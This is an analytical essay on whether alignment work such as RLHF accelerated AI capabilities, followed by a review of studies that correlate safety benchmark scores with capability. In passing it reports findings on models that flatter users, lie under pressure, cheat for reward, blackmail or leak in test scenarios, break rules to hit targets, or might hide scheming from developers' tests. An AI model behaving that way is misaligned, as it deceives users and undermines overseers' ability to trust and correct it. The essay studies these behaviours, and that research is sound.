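Mallaby, as Ngo quotes him, credits Irving with changing this. Irving knew that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2, but he couldn't tell his new colleagues. He argued that a model can learn about the world from text alone, because the people who wrote it had experienced the world. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving then led development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. The title of the Sparrow paper presented the chatbot as an improvement in alignment.

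Ngo thinks Sparrow was important for Gemini, Google's later family of models. He quotes Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who had doubted that the method would work but later concluded that "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." This is good evidence that RLHF changed Hassabis's mind about chatbots, but not of how much of Gemini came from Sparrow.

Some people at DeepMind also argued that language models were a safer route to human-level AI than reinforcement learning, so speeding up their development would be good for safety. Ngo suspects that they weren't sincere, because anyone afraid of reinforcement learning should have hesitated to pioneer RLHF. This inference is weak because RLHF only adjusts a model that has already learned from human writing. Someone could reasonably accept RLHF while fearing an agent that learns everything it knows by pursuing rewards.

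The phrase "under the banner of safety" also fits DeepMind less well than the other two companies. A commenter who worked in its communications and policy department from 2018 agrees that alignment and capabilities became intertwined there, but remembers the department guiding researchers to dismiss questions about existential risk as science-fiction alarmism, and says it took months of internal pressure to change that. For several years, then, some employees cited safety to one another as a reason more than the company advertised it.

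### Anthropic

The evidence about Anthropic depends least on memory, because the company explained its reasoning in its first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. In the passages Ngo quotes, the researchers described most earlier alignment work as narrow or speculative. They wrote that this had once been excusable because general and highly capable AIs "were not available for investigation". Now that large language models existed, they planned to work on alignment directly by training an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless.

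Ngo objects that the researchers were creating an assistant to have something to align, rather than making an existing one more helpful, honest and harmless. Their assistant became the predecessor of Claude, Anthropic's commercial model. He finds it absurd to describe this as tackling alignment directly.

The objection is right about the effect, but it doesn't show that the stated aim was false. Anthropic did use its assistants for research. The experiments by Bai and colleagues on the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness required a model that could hold a conversation and be trained in different ways. That model also needed little further work to become a product, and the company would not have had to choose between studying it and releasing it.

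Christiano, Irving and Leike had justified RLHF as a first step towards better ways for people to oversee AI. Ngo also complains that the next step hardly ever came. He knows of only two attempts at more principled oversight research at OpenAI, and neither went far. Anthropic now also uses AI systems to write tests for other models and to help people look for those models' faults, and Ngo thinks the company relies on these systems too heavily to know reliably whether its current models are deceiving it.

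### Christiano's defence

Christiano wrote his defence in January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT appeared, and said he still stood behind the work. He argued that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He thought that training on good examples worked nearly as well and that makeshift techniques could fix many of the obvious problems. He expected RLHF to matter more with time, but that would also give other people more reason to develop it. He also expected the side effects of safety research to be generally small, because few people do it and they aren't trying to speed anything up.

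Christiano claimed that work on RLHF gave researchers a chance to start on harder problems. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they had no interest in how such training might go wrong. More ambitious proposals, including debate, use many of the same components. Researchers needed a working version of the simple method before they could observe its failures or build on it. However, Christiano wrote in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that improving RLHF is not automatically alignment research and needs an argument that it addresses an important failure.

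In a footnote he added much later, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten. He guessed that this work sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two estimates are consistent, since 0.2% to 0.4% of four years is about three to six days.

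If other people would soon have developed RLHF, Christiano's team deserves little blame for its commercial effects, but also little credit for its benefits. He answers that developing it early let researchers move on sooner to debate and similar methods, and gave the field a cleaner method than it might otherwise have adopted. But the later methods were slow to arrive. He had expected them to start working on models about the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and was wrong by a factor of about 100. He calls this the most compelling argument against his impact, since he could have waited for others to build RLHF and meanwhile worked on something that needed less powerful models.

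He made a second concession that brings him closer to Ngo. He thinks the best argument that safety researchers did harm is about their role in training language models at all, rather than about RLHF.

### The ten billion dollars

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Christiano posted his defence, replied that he was "very confused" by it. ChatGPT had just become a sensation, and Habryka thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between it and GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT alone had led to something like $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities by raising OpenAI's value and setting off a race between Google and Microsoft, and he attributed most of that to RLHF. He also recalled telling people, including Christiano, for two years that RLHF was removing an obstacle to commercial use.

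Christiano disagreed about the cause. The underlying models had improved a good deal since GPT-3, and ChatGPT was easy to access, talked directly to ordinary users, and appeared when most people had no idea how good language models had become. He argued that people would have been surprised sooner or later, probably by GPT-4. He thought the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had trained ChatGPT by supervised learning on good dialogues.

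To justify his $10 billion figure for ChatGPT, Habryka estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion. He guessed that investment could vary by about 50% from year to year and that products accounted for half of the variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8% to 20% of that, a plausible share for the most successful AI product so far. Another participant thought the totals were inflated, because if four large companies each spent $50 billion, each could support about 55,000 people and their equipment, out of a total workforce of 100,000 to 200,000 per company.

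Christiano had not realised that Habryka was counting investment so broadly, and said he was probably happy to accept a 2% to 5% increase in investment. He still thought that without the ChatGPT release, human-level AI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka thought the difference would be eight to sixteen weeks, because he expected the new money to go more directly into building such systems. Habryka was at least as worried that large and less careful companies had entered the race, which would make AI harder to regulate.

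The $10 billion figure is therefore a guess, based on other guesses, about the effect of ChatGPT as a whole. To estimate the effect of alignment research from it, one also has to know how much of ChatGPT's success depended on RLHF.

### Whether supervised fine-tuning would have been enough

The closest thing to a direct comparison is between two OpenAI models without a chat interface. Commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* explained that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. The latter came out a few days before ChatGPT. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was better, but only modestly. One user had found dialogues with text-davinci-002 unimpressive, then noticed a clear improvement in ChatGPT on the day it was released. Another found ChatGPT about as good as text-davinci-003 but more annoying.

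These comparisons don't isolate the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI may also have changed the pretraining data or other parts of the process. OpenAI also used human feedback to train text-davinci-002, apparently by fine-tuning it on the outputs that human reviewers rated most highly, which some researchers count as a simple form of reinforcement learning. Even if that method would have been enough for ChatGPT, that wouldn't show that OpenAI could have built it without human ratings.

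Ngo rejects Christiano's claim by citing a result from OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, in which contractors preferred the small RLHF model to a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. When quoting the result, he mistakenly adds that the larger model had received supervised fine-tuning. The result shows that RLHF made a model far more pleasing than a raw text predictor, which Christiano never denied, but not that supervised fine-tuning would have fallen short.

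Beth Barnes, another alignment researcher, made the different criticism that the small model had probably learned to please the particular contractors who judged it. Ngo first answered that this didn't much affect his point, but later accepted that it could greatly reduce the factor of 100. However, the InstructGPT team's check with new contractors counts somewhat against her criticism.

The other example is Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023 and that soon became known for unhinged replies. Ngo states as a fact that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. Habryka had used the same example three years earlier, but said he was relying on guesses by the writer Gwern Branwen. If the guesses are right, Sydney suggests that a chatbot without RLHF was not fit to sell. But another participant noted that two other models without RLHF, text-davinci-002 and LaMDA,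 a Google dialogue model from early 2022, did not repeat themselves the way Sydney did. The cause may instead have been poor training data. Habryka agreed that this was plausible, but doubted it enough to suggest a bet.

Most of this evidence fits one participant's guess that the two methods differ modestly in the quality of their best answers and more in how well they prevent bad ones. A supervised ChatGPT would probably still have astonished the public, but it would have embarrassed OpenAI more often, which matters a great deal to a company deciding whether to launch or keep a product. Christiano's "very similar" therefore seems too strong, as does Habryka's view that most of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF.

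### Who else was close

Habryka noted that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up RLHF by the time ChatGPT came out. He excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Sparrow is also weak evidence for Christiano's case, because Irving had brought his experience from the same OpenAI team. Christiano pointed to Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. He argued that Schulman, who specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded, would have built this or something as good anyway. Habryka answered that Schulman was concerned about safety and might have stopped if someone had argued forcefully enough that the work was removing a commercial bottleneck. Christiano doubted it, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

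Anthropic may have been closer than anyone to releasing a chatbot like ChatGPT. Ngo gives it credit for not releasing Claude first. A commenter had heard from several people, and from Amodei in an interview, that Anthropic had a usable chatbot before OpenAI did and held it back for fear of speeding up the race. The commenter wanted confirmation from someone with less at stake. If this account is true, OpenAI could have correctly said that a competitor had a chatbot ready, but that competitor had also justified its work as necessary for alignment.

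Ngo's best point is that each group said someone else would do it, when the most likely someone else was another group of alignment researchers. Suppose three such groups would each launch a chatbot, in January, April and July, and the first company with no interest in alignment would launch one two years after January. If only the January group holds back, the first chatbot arrives three months later. If only one of the others holds back, the first chatbot still arrives in January. If all three hold back, it arrives two years later. Each group can therefore be right that its own decision matters little, even though the three together bring the first launch forward by two years.

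The opposite mistake is to count the same impact twice. A participant in the earlier exchange noted that if neither of two founders would have started a company without the other, each can claim the company's entire impact, and the claims add up to twice the actual impact. Estimates of acceleration are therefore comparable only if they remove the same people or events from history, and the estimates in this debate remove different ones.

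| Who made the estimate | What they imagine removing | How much later powerful AI would arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |
| A commenter on Ngo's essay | Work on capabilities by the whole alignment community | At most 24–48 months |

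The commenter who gave the last estimate thinks that organisations with no connection to alignment had been scaling up their computing since 2012 and would have reached the same point anyway. LaMDA partly supports this, since it shows that Google had a competent dialogue model without RLHF months before ChatGPT. None of the four numbers comes from a model that others could check. But a delay of a few days is compatible with one of a few years if the first describes one researcher and the second a community. Even if Christiano's defence is entirely correct, it addresses only the case of one researcher.

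Ngo's claim about motives is harder to assess. He thinks prestige, money and a wish to matter made people accept poor arguments, and he includes himself, saying that prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI. A commenter on *What just happened?* pointed out that Christiano and Jacob Hilton, who had worked on WebGPT, both left OpenAI for a small organisation doing alignment theory, and argued that prestige-seekers would be unlikely to do this. Ngo answered that people get most of the benefits from a few years at a leading company, so leaving also fits his account. But if his account fits both staying and leaving, neither is evidence for it.

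The other reply concerned Yudkowsky, a critic of the AI companies, who had praised the paper in which OpenAI's team refined RLHF for summarising text. He praised it because the researchers had foreseen that pushing the reward too far would break the method, and then measured where it broke. Ngo called this surprising and useful, and said it moved him somewhat towards thinking the work had been a reasonable bet that looks bad only in hindsight.

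### A reply from Anthropic

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, wrote the most substantial response from inside the companies that Ngo criticises. He agreed with much of the history and thought he would have made the same decisions as Christiano. He accepted that he should change what he works on if those decisions had made things worse, but he was not convinced that they had.

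Marks considers it "basically inevitable" that progress in alignment speeds up commercial use, and capabilities with it, because many of the most visible faults of AI products are alignment faults. A method that solved some deeper problem would very likely improve today's products too. If so, one can't tell bad alignment research from good by its commercial side effects, since both would have them. He adds that developers still compete mainly on intelligence and only secondarily on alignment, because very intelligent models are valuable even when they aren't well aligned.

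He also argued that Ngo had counted the harms and assumed the benefits were close to zero. He wrote that current models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't, largely because they refrain from it. They also reason in text people can read and help with tasks whose results nobody can check automatically. He thinks building AI from language models probably contributed to all of this. He defended RLHF as a necessary baseline. If researchers had gone straight to debate and it had seemed to work, they could not have told whether the success came from the debate or just from the human ratings.

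Ngo accepted that many things had gone better than expected, but thought most of them were luck. He declined to weigh benefits against harms because he doesn't believe anyone can do it reliably. His argument is incomplete because, as he acknowledges, he can show that people reasoned badly about the alternatives without showing that the alternatives were better. Most readers who, like Marks, have to decide where to work need some view on whether they were better.

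Another commenter argued against Marks that companies would eventually have done commercially useful alignment work anyway, because they already want to fix faults that customers can see. Doing it early, the commenter said, moves the whole schedule forward and leaves fewer years for the obscure problems that no company will pay anyone to solve. Someone else in the thread agreed only that people who work on obvious problems make less difference than they expect, and pointed out that a problem can be obvious enough for a company to work on without being obvious enough for the world to stop and wait for the answer.

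Marks's description of his job supports the idea that alignment and capabilities research overlap. He wrote that researchers with no particular interest in safety can often do alignment work on commercial models. He now publishes less than he used to, partly because some of his results make models more valuable, and publishing them would mean arguing with colleagues who care more about winning the commercial race or worry about helping competitors.

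Irving, who had helped start the language model work at two of the three companies, later moved to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. In a statement that Ngo quotes, he wrote that technical safety work inside the companies improves safety and also speeds up AI. He had hoped the first effect would outweigh the second, and still thought the arguments for this were often correct, but found them "uneasy to live in day to day". He gave no estimate of either effect in the statement.

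### When misalignment blocks a product

In another reply to Marks under *What just happened?*, a commenter gives alignment a larger role in competition than Marks does. The commenter argues that a company that ships too destructive a product will face lawsuits, arrests or regulation, so aligning the current model is always one of the main bottlenecks to releasing it and starting on the next. If so, Marks can't credit alignment research with preventing all the damage that badly aligned models would have done, because companies could not have released such models at the same rate.

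The case fits Marks's claim that alignment faults are product faults, and suggests that he may have understated how much they matter to competition. Intelligence may still decide which model customers want, but a company can't sell a model it doesn't dare to release. Fixing this fault will make the model safer and allow OpenAI to sell it. Others also have more reason to do this work than they did in 2017, when, by Christiano's account, few researchers thought that training on human judgements was practical enough to bother with. A company with a finished model it can't release has a strong reason to pay for a solution, whether or not the alignment community offers to help.

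## How safety scores and capability scores move together across models

Marks drew on experience at one company to argue that progress in alignment inevitably helps capabilities. If this holds generally, models that score well on capability tests should also score well on safety tests. Researchers can check this by giving both kinds of test to many models, without guessing what other laboratories would otherwise have built.

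In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) asked safety researchers to start by measuring how much a proposed method improves both the safety property it targets and a proxy for general ability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs to classify. Starting from model A, one method might produce model B, which is safer but no more capable, and another might produce model C, which is safer and more capable. They consider B the clearer improvement, because extra capability can make a model safer or more dangerous. The gain in capability from A to C is a capabilities externality.

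One example is anomaly detection, in which a model flags inputs that look unlike its training data. More accurate image classifiers have generally been better at this, so a team could raise its safety score just by building a better classifier. But some methods have improved detection without changing accuracy much.

They were wary of human preferences as a target for safety research, because users prefer smarter models. They thought truthfulness was a mixture of accuracy (knowing more facts), calibration (judging how sure to be), and honesty (asserting only what the model believes), and they advised safety researchers to concentrate on the last two. They also anticipated the objection that researchers can study some safety problems only in more capable models, and answered that the rest of the field would build those models anyway.

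Hendrycks and Mazeika called the goal a better balance, or ratio, between safety and capabilities. They used "ratio" loosely, since nobody has a common unit for measuring the two.

### From a table of scores to a correlation

Two years later, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. It examined which safety benchmark scores improve whenever a model becomes more capable, even if nobody has worked on its safety.

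They began with a table $B$ that had a row for each model and a column for each capability benchmark. They rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more because of its units. Then they computed the table's first principal component. This is a set of weights $w_1, \dots, w_b$, one per benchmark and with squares that add up to 1, that spreads the models' weighted totals as widely as possible. A model's weighted total is its capability score:

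$$\text{score}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{b} B_{ij}\, w_j$$

When models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, this total works like a mark for general ability. In the last step, the researchers ranked the models by capability score, ranked them again by a safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two orders agreed. For $n$ models without ties, the measure they used, Spearman's rank correlation, is

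$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. It equals 1 when the orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Ren and colleagues call the result the benchmark's capabilities correlation and write it as a percentage. They score every safety benchmark so that higher means safer.

The five models in this table are invented, and so are their scores.

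| Invented model | Maths | Knowledge | Capability score | Truthfulness | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | −2.0 | 35 | 60 |
| B | 30 | 70 | 0.0 | 50 | 80 |
| C | 40 | 50 | −0.5 | 45 | 90 |
| D | 50 | 60 | 0.5 | 70 | 55 |
| E | 60 | 80 | 2.0 | 65 | 75 |

Because there are only two capability benchmarks and they rise together, the first component weights them equally, at about 0.71 each. Model E is 1.41 standard deviations above average on both, so its capability score is 0.71 × (1.41 + 1.41), or 2.0. Model B is as far below average in maths as it is above average in knowledge, so it scores 0. The component explains 85% of the variance in the two sets of benchmark scores.

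The models rank A, C, B, D, E in capability, from weakest to strongest. The truthfulness order is the same except that D and E swap places. Those two models each have a rank difference of 1, so $\sum d_i^2$ is 2 and the correlation is 0.90. For jailbreak resistance, which means refusing harmful requests disguised to get past a model's training, the order is D, A, E, B, C. The squared differences add up to 24, and the correlation is −0.20. A developer could therefore raise its truthfulness score just by building a stronger model, but couldn't expect the same of jailbreak resistance.

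Ren and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on the scores of 26 openly available chat models, ranging from half a billion to 180 billion parameters, on 12 capability benchmarks. The first component explained 70.8% of the variance. Among 27 base models, which were pretrained but not trained for chat, it explained 78.3%. The base models' capability scores had a 96.5% correlation with their training compute.

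Two benchmarks of alignment with human preferences tracked capability closely. MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 conversational questions, had a capabilities correlation of 78.7%. The correlation was 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. For comparison, the average correlation between pairs of capability benchmarks was 67.5%, and the researchers treat anything below 40% as low.

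The comparison with 67.5% makes the preference benchmarks look a little more like capability tests than they are, because it compares their correlation with a composite score to the correlation between single benchmarks, which are noisier. Averaging the paper's figures gives a correlation of about 83% between the 12 capability benchmarks and the composite, though this is somewhat inflated because the composite includes each of them. Chatbot Arena's correlation is about the same as the lowest of the 12, which is 61.5% for a set of competition mathematics problems. This doesn't change the main finding that across many models, as with InstructGPT, a preference score doesn't measure alignment separately from capability.

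### Which safety scores rise with capability and which fall

Other safety benchmarks gave very different results. The table shows a selection for chat models.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Capabilities correlation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2 |
| ANLI | Handles language puzzles written to fool older models | 81.5 |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Picks the truth over a common misconception | 81.2 |
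| Discrim-Eval | Makes similar decisions about different groups | 33.2 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows less preference for stereotypes | 28.5 |
| GCG attacks | Withstands computer-generated strings that provoke harmful answers | −28.4 |
| Human jailbreaks | Withstands disguised requests written by people | −31.4 |
| MACHIAVELLI (power) | Seeks less power in text adventure games | −46.1 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the answer the user prefers | −66.8 |
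| WMDP (biosecurity) | Knows less that could help make biological weapons | −87.5 |

The ethics results suggest a difference between knowledge and behaviour. Stronger models are better at recognising what people consider wrong, but in this sample they were also more inclined to flatter the user. They scored worse on power-seeking too, although MACHIAVELLI scores varied so little that the models' ranking means less than the correlation suggests. Ren and colleagues offer the distinction tentatively and warn against using it to predict a benchmark's correlation with capabilities, since one of their main conclusions is that such intuitions often fail and researchers have to measure the correlation.

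A small change in a test could greatly change how its scores correlated with capability across models. BBQ is a set of questions about people from different social groups. In its ambiguous version, the passage doesn't contain enough information to answer, and a biased model may fall back on a stereotype. Scores on this version had a correlation of −37.3% with capability. In the other version, the passage settles the answer, so the questions mostly test reading, and the correlation was 76.8%. BBQ included the second version only as a contrast to the first, but Google DeepMind reported it as a safety result for its Gemma models. Ren and colleagues cite this as an example of safetywashing, their term for presenting a general capability gain as progress in safety. They blame the practice partly on public relations and grant applications, and partly on a habit of counting anything a well-known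 safety researcher publishes as safety research.

TruthfulQA shows a similar split. When models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list, the share of true answers had a 32.8% correlation with capability scores, while the score for answers that were both true and informative had a 72.9% correlation. As with InstructGPT, a model can score well on truth alone by saying little.

For calibration, the researchers compared scores with accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, instead of with the capability score. A common measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while a direct measure of calibration error had one of only 20.1%. The arithmetic explains the gap. If $c$ is the confidence a model states and $p_c$ is the share of answers at that confidence that are right, then

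$$\text{Brier score} = \mathbb{E}\big[(p_c - c)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[p_c(1-p_c)\big]$$

and lower is better. The first term is calibration error. Take one model that always states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, and another that always states 90% and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.24 and the second 0.09. Anyone comparing the two by Brier score would credit the second with better calibration when it only knows more.

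WMDP safety scores correlate negatively with capabilities almost by definition, because the benchmark counts knowledge of dangerous biology, chemistry and computer security as unsafe, and models that know more in general also know more about these subjects. Alignment would therefore nearly always appear to keep pace with capabilities if measured by MT-Bench and to fall behind if measured by WMDP, and either result would reflect the choice of benchmark more than the state of alignment.

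The jailbreak results are more informative. When the researchers gave base models undisguised harmful requests, safety fell as capability rose, with a correlation of −65.5%. Among chat models, the correlation was only −18.2%. A likely reason is that stronger text predictors write more usable harmful answers, while chat training teaches models to refuse regardless of their capability. If so, safety training had an effect that greater capability alone would not have had.

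### What the correlations leave open

A capabilities correlation describes a benchmark across a particular set of models, and it doesn't show what any training method does. Suppose the developers of all five invented models adopt a method that raises truthfulness by ten points without changing maths or knowledge scores. The order of the models stays the same, so the correlation is still 0.90, even though the method improved only safety. In the real data, calibration got worse with a similar result. Chat models had 11.5% more calibration error on average than base models, but the researchers found no major change in the correlation between calibration error and accuracy.

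Money can also produce a correlation. Suppose only the developers of D and E can afford a new defence against jailbreaks, which raises D's score from 55 to 85 and E's from 75 to 95. The correlation for jailbreak resistance rises from −0.20 to 0.70. The stronger models are now the safer ones because their developers paid for both capability and safety, and a company that spent its whole budget on capability would not get the same result. Comparing models from a single developer reduces this problem. Eight of the 26 chat models were different sizes of Qwen-1.5, so the results include some comparisons of this kind, but the sample also has fewer than 26 independent cases.

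A high correlation between safety and capability scores might mean that safety research has succeeded. Ren and colleagues would welcome techniques that make a safety property improve as models grow, because researchers could then move on to problems that larger models won't solve. Once every developer used such a technique, scores on the benchmark for that property would correlate highly with capabilities, and a newcomer who saw only the correlation might dismiss the area as capabilities research.

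*Safetywashing* makes a weaker case against scalable oversight than against its other targets. It tests models on GPQA and on QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages, because oversight researchers often use both. Scores on the two benchmarks had correlations of 77.7% and 88.8% with general capability, and the paper concludes that many oversight methods repackage general capability work. But oversight experiments use these questions to test whether people without the expertise can get right answers from a model and notice when it misleads them. A model's own accuracy doesn't measure either. The paper's point about usage is better, since people had begun to apply the term "scalable oversight" to process supervision aimed at higher mathematics scores.

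A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, as the researchers point out. A test that gave random marks would have a correlation near zero. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found subtler faults in benchmarks for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. R-Judge asks a model to say whether records of an agent's actions are safe or unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on the benchmark's main measure, more than five of the 21 models tested, all of which could tell some safe records from unsafe ones.

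AgentHarm, another benchmark in the study, scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. The safest of 18 models by this measure was Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest, which got 30% on GPQA, where guessing would get 25%. It may have refused most of the tasks, or it may not have been capable enough to finish them. A benchmark like this can have a low or negative capabilities correlation merely because weak models fail at harmful tasks as well as harmless ones.

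If a company reports that its new, larger model does better on a safety benchmark whose scores have an 80% correlation with capability scores, the result is not evidence of progress on safety in particular. To show that, the company would have to compare the same model with and without the safety method, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended. Ren and colleagues doubt that this norm would last once a benchmark became popular, and prefer benchmarks designed so that greater capability doesn't raise the score.

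### Newer models

The models in *Safetywashing* are now far weaker than the best current models, and its main analysis included none of the leading commercial models. Studies since 2025 have covered reasoning models, agents and commercial systems. Most find a weak or inconsistent relation between capability and safety, though their definitions of both vary.

Honesty is the clearest case of a property that researchers have separated from capability. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) describes a test that establishes what a model believes and then checks whether it will say something else under pressure. Across 27 models, training compute correlated positively with accuracy (87.3%) and negatively with honesty (−59.9%). This supports the advice to separate honesty from accuracy, and it fits the earlier result on sycophancy. It also shows why the label matters, since a single "truthfulness" score that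 mixed the two could have risen or fallen with compute.

The same problem affects *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which found that the most capable models often had lower safety scores. Its safety score averages four numbers, two of which fall when a model knows more about hazardous biology, so strong models start at a disadvantage. Hazardous knowledge seemed to be independent of the rate at which models refused harmful requests when the two were plotted against each other. *PropensityBench* (2025) leaves knowledge out and measures how inclined models are to take dangerous actions in areas such as cybersecurity and self-proliferation. Its safety score correlated at only about 0.10 with models' ratings in the public voting on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena).

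Correlations like these can change a lot with the choice of models. Among the first seven models Wang and colleagues examined, those better at recognising harmless records in R-Judge seemed less safe on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. Among 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Small samples are common in this literature, so a striking correlation among seven or ten models deserves little trust.

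Their larger comparisons suggest that capability scores track success at a job differently from safe behavior. A capability score made from MMLU and GPQA had a correlation of 0.60 with success at customer service tasks and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The correlation for blackmail and leaks weakened to −0.16 when they expanded the comparison from 21 models to 40, but this change could be due to chance. The correlation with resistance to jailbreaks rose from 0.08 to 0.34 after a similar expansion, which was also too uncertain to call a real shift.

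The developer seems to matter more than these figures would suggest. Within single organisations, the correlations between capability and the two safety measures varied in sign and averaged −0.14 and 0.26. Models of similar capability from different organisations often differed in safety. For example, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral 8x22B both got about 33% on GPQA, but on AgentHarm, which rates safety from 0 to 1, Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.81 and Mixtral 8x22B scored 0.24. Wang and colleagues don't claim to know the cause. An obvious possibility is that the models received different amounts of safety training. If so, developers have a good deal of choice over how safe a model of a given capability is.

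*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten leading models in ten languages. Higher scores on a multilingual version of MMLU tended to accompany greater cultural sensitivity (a correlation of 0.84) and a lower attack success rate (−0.47). The researchers then subtracted each model's average and each language's average to see whether a model was unusually safe in the languages where it was unusually able. The correlations shrank to 0.23 and −0.03, so general differences between models and between languages produced most of the pattern. This doesn't show that ability had no effect, because the subtraction also removes differences in overall ability between models.

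Comparing models of different sizes within one family comes closer to holding the developer's choices fixed. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reported that safety increased with size in Google's Gemma family and decreased with size in the GPT-OSS, Qwen and Llama families. It also compared two versions of the same Qwen base model, one trained to follow instructions directly and one trained to reason first, and found a large difference in safety. Pretraining can't explain that difference, because both versions had the same pretraining.

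*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares model sizes in more detail, using scenarios that test whether an agent will break a rule to reach a target. In 12.5% of cases, the smaller gpt-oss model behaved safely and the larger one didn't. In 16.2% of cases, the larger Qwen3.6 model behaved safely and the smaller one didn't, while the larger model did worse in only 1.2%. The researchers assume that each company trained both its models in the same way. Outsiders can't confirm this, especially for the larger Qwen model, which its owner has not released openly.

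The most recent results come from *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests 15 models, including some of the strongest available, on scenarios about human rights in everyday life. Each model gets one score for capability and another for safety, meaning how well it avoids physical and social harm. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on safety. Two Gemini models scored about 0.6 points higher than a weaker one on capability but at most 0.11 higher on safety. GPT-6.1-sol had the highest capability score by half a point, but it was barely safer than Kimi K2.6, which scored more than a point lower on capability. This is one narrow benchmark, but its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models automatically become safer as they become more capable.

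One reason for the mixed findings is that "safety" covers many unrelated things. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 benchmarks and finds that those labelled with the same capability, such as reasoning, tend to rank models in the same order, while those labelled with the same safety concept often don't. The paper does not conclude that the benchmarks are flawed, because a concept like fairness may have several parts that vary independently. This makes it hard to tell whether alignment is falling behind. A single score, such as the first principal component, can reasonably summarise a model's capabilities, but there is no good evidence that a similar score for safety would mean anything.

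### Better alignment and higher stakes

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, is more optimistic about the direction of the trend. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026), he argues that models become more aligned as they become more capable, on several measures, including compliance with the written specification of their behaviour. But he thinks they are improving too slowly for the higher stakes that come with greater capability. Developers have not fully solved dishonesty, cheating for reward or vulnerability to attack, while people are giving models work in which mistakes do more harm.

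Alignment can improve from one model to the next and still fall behind, if we compare it with what the situation requires instead of with capability scores. Suppose a model does something harmful in one of every 1,000 tasks and its successor in one of every 2,000, but people trust the successor with ten times as many tasks of the same importance. The successor is twice as safe per task, but the number of harmful actions still rises fivefold.

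As the word "fake" in his title indicates, Barak drew the curves by hand to illustrate his intuitions and did not base them on measurements. They show actual alignment rising more slowly than the alignment that society needs. He deliberately left the vertical scale vague, and a gap that would be modest on a linear scale could mean a hundredfold difference in failure rates on a logarithmic one.

The data support the optimistic half of Barak's claim only in places. He may mainly have meant successive models from the same developer, and most of the studies don't test that directly because they compare models from many developers at once. Comparisons within model families come closest, but their results conflict. Barak also mentions compliance with a developer's own specification, which none of these benchmarks measures. A developer might well make steady progress on compliance without its models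 becoming any more truthful under pressure.

Critics object that Barak can only have seen a fall in detected misalignment. Developers train against the misbehaviour they notice, so a model would look better on their tests over time even if some misbehaviour remained hidden. Barak partly agrees. He thinks models so far show little sign of scheming or colluding with one another, which lets developers use some models to monitor others, and he regards this as perhaps the most important good news in AI safety. He adds that if models did begin to scheme, even measuring their alignment would be hard, because they already recognise a good deal about their situation.

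Hardly any measurements bear on the pessimistic half, that alignment is not improving fast enough. Benchmarks measure the failure rate on a fixed set of tasks. Comparing that rate with the stakes also requires knowing how many consequential tasks people give the models, how much harm each kind of failure causes, and how many failures people catch in time.

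## Counting staff, papers and compute, and what falling behind means

Nobody has a good single score for alignment, so many people who say it is falling behind capabilities instead compare how many people work on each, how many papers they publish, or how much computing power companies give them. These things are easier to count than alignment itself, but counting them requires deciding which work is alignment research, and the current figures are based on different ways of deciding this.

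### Staff

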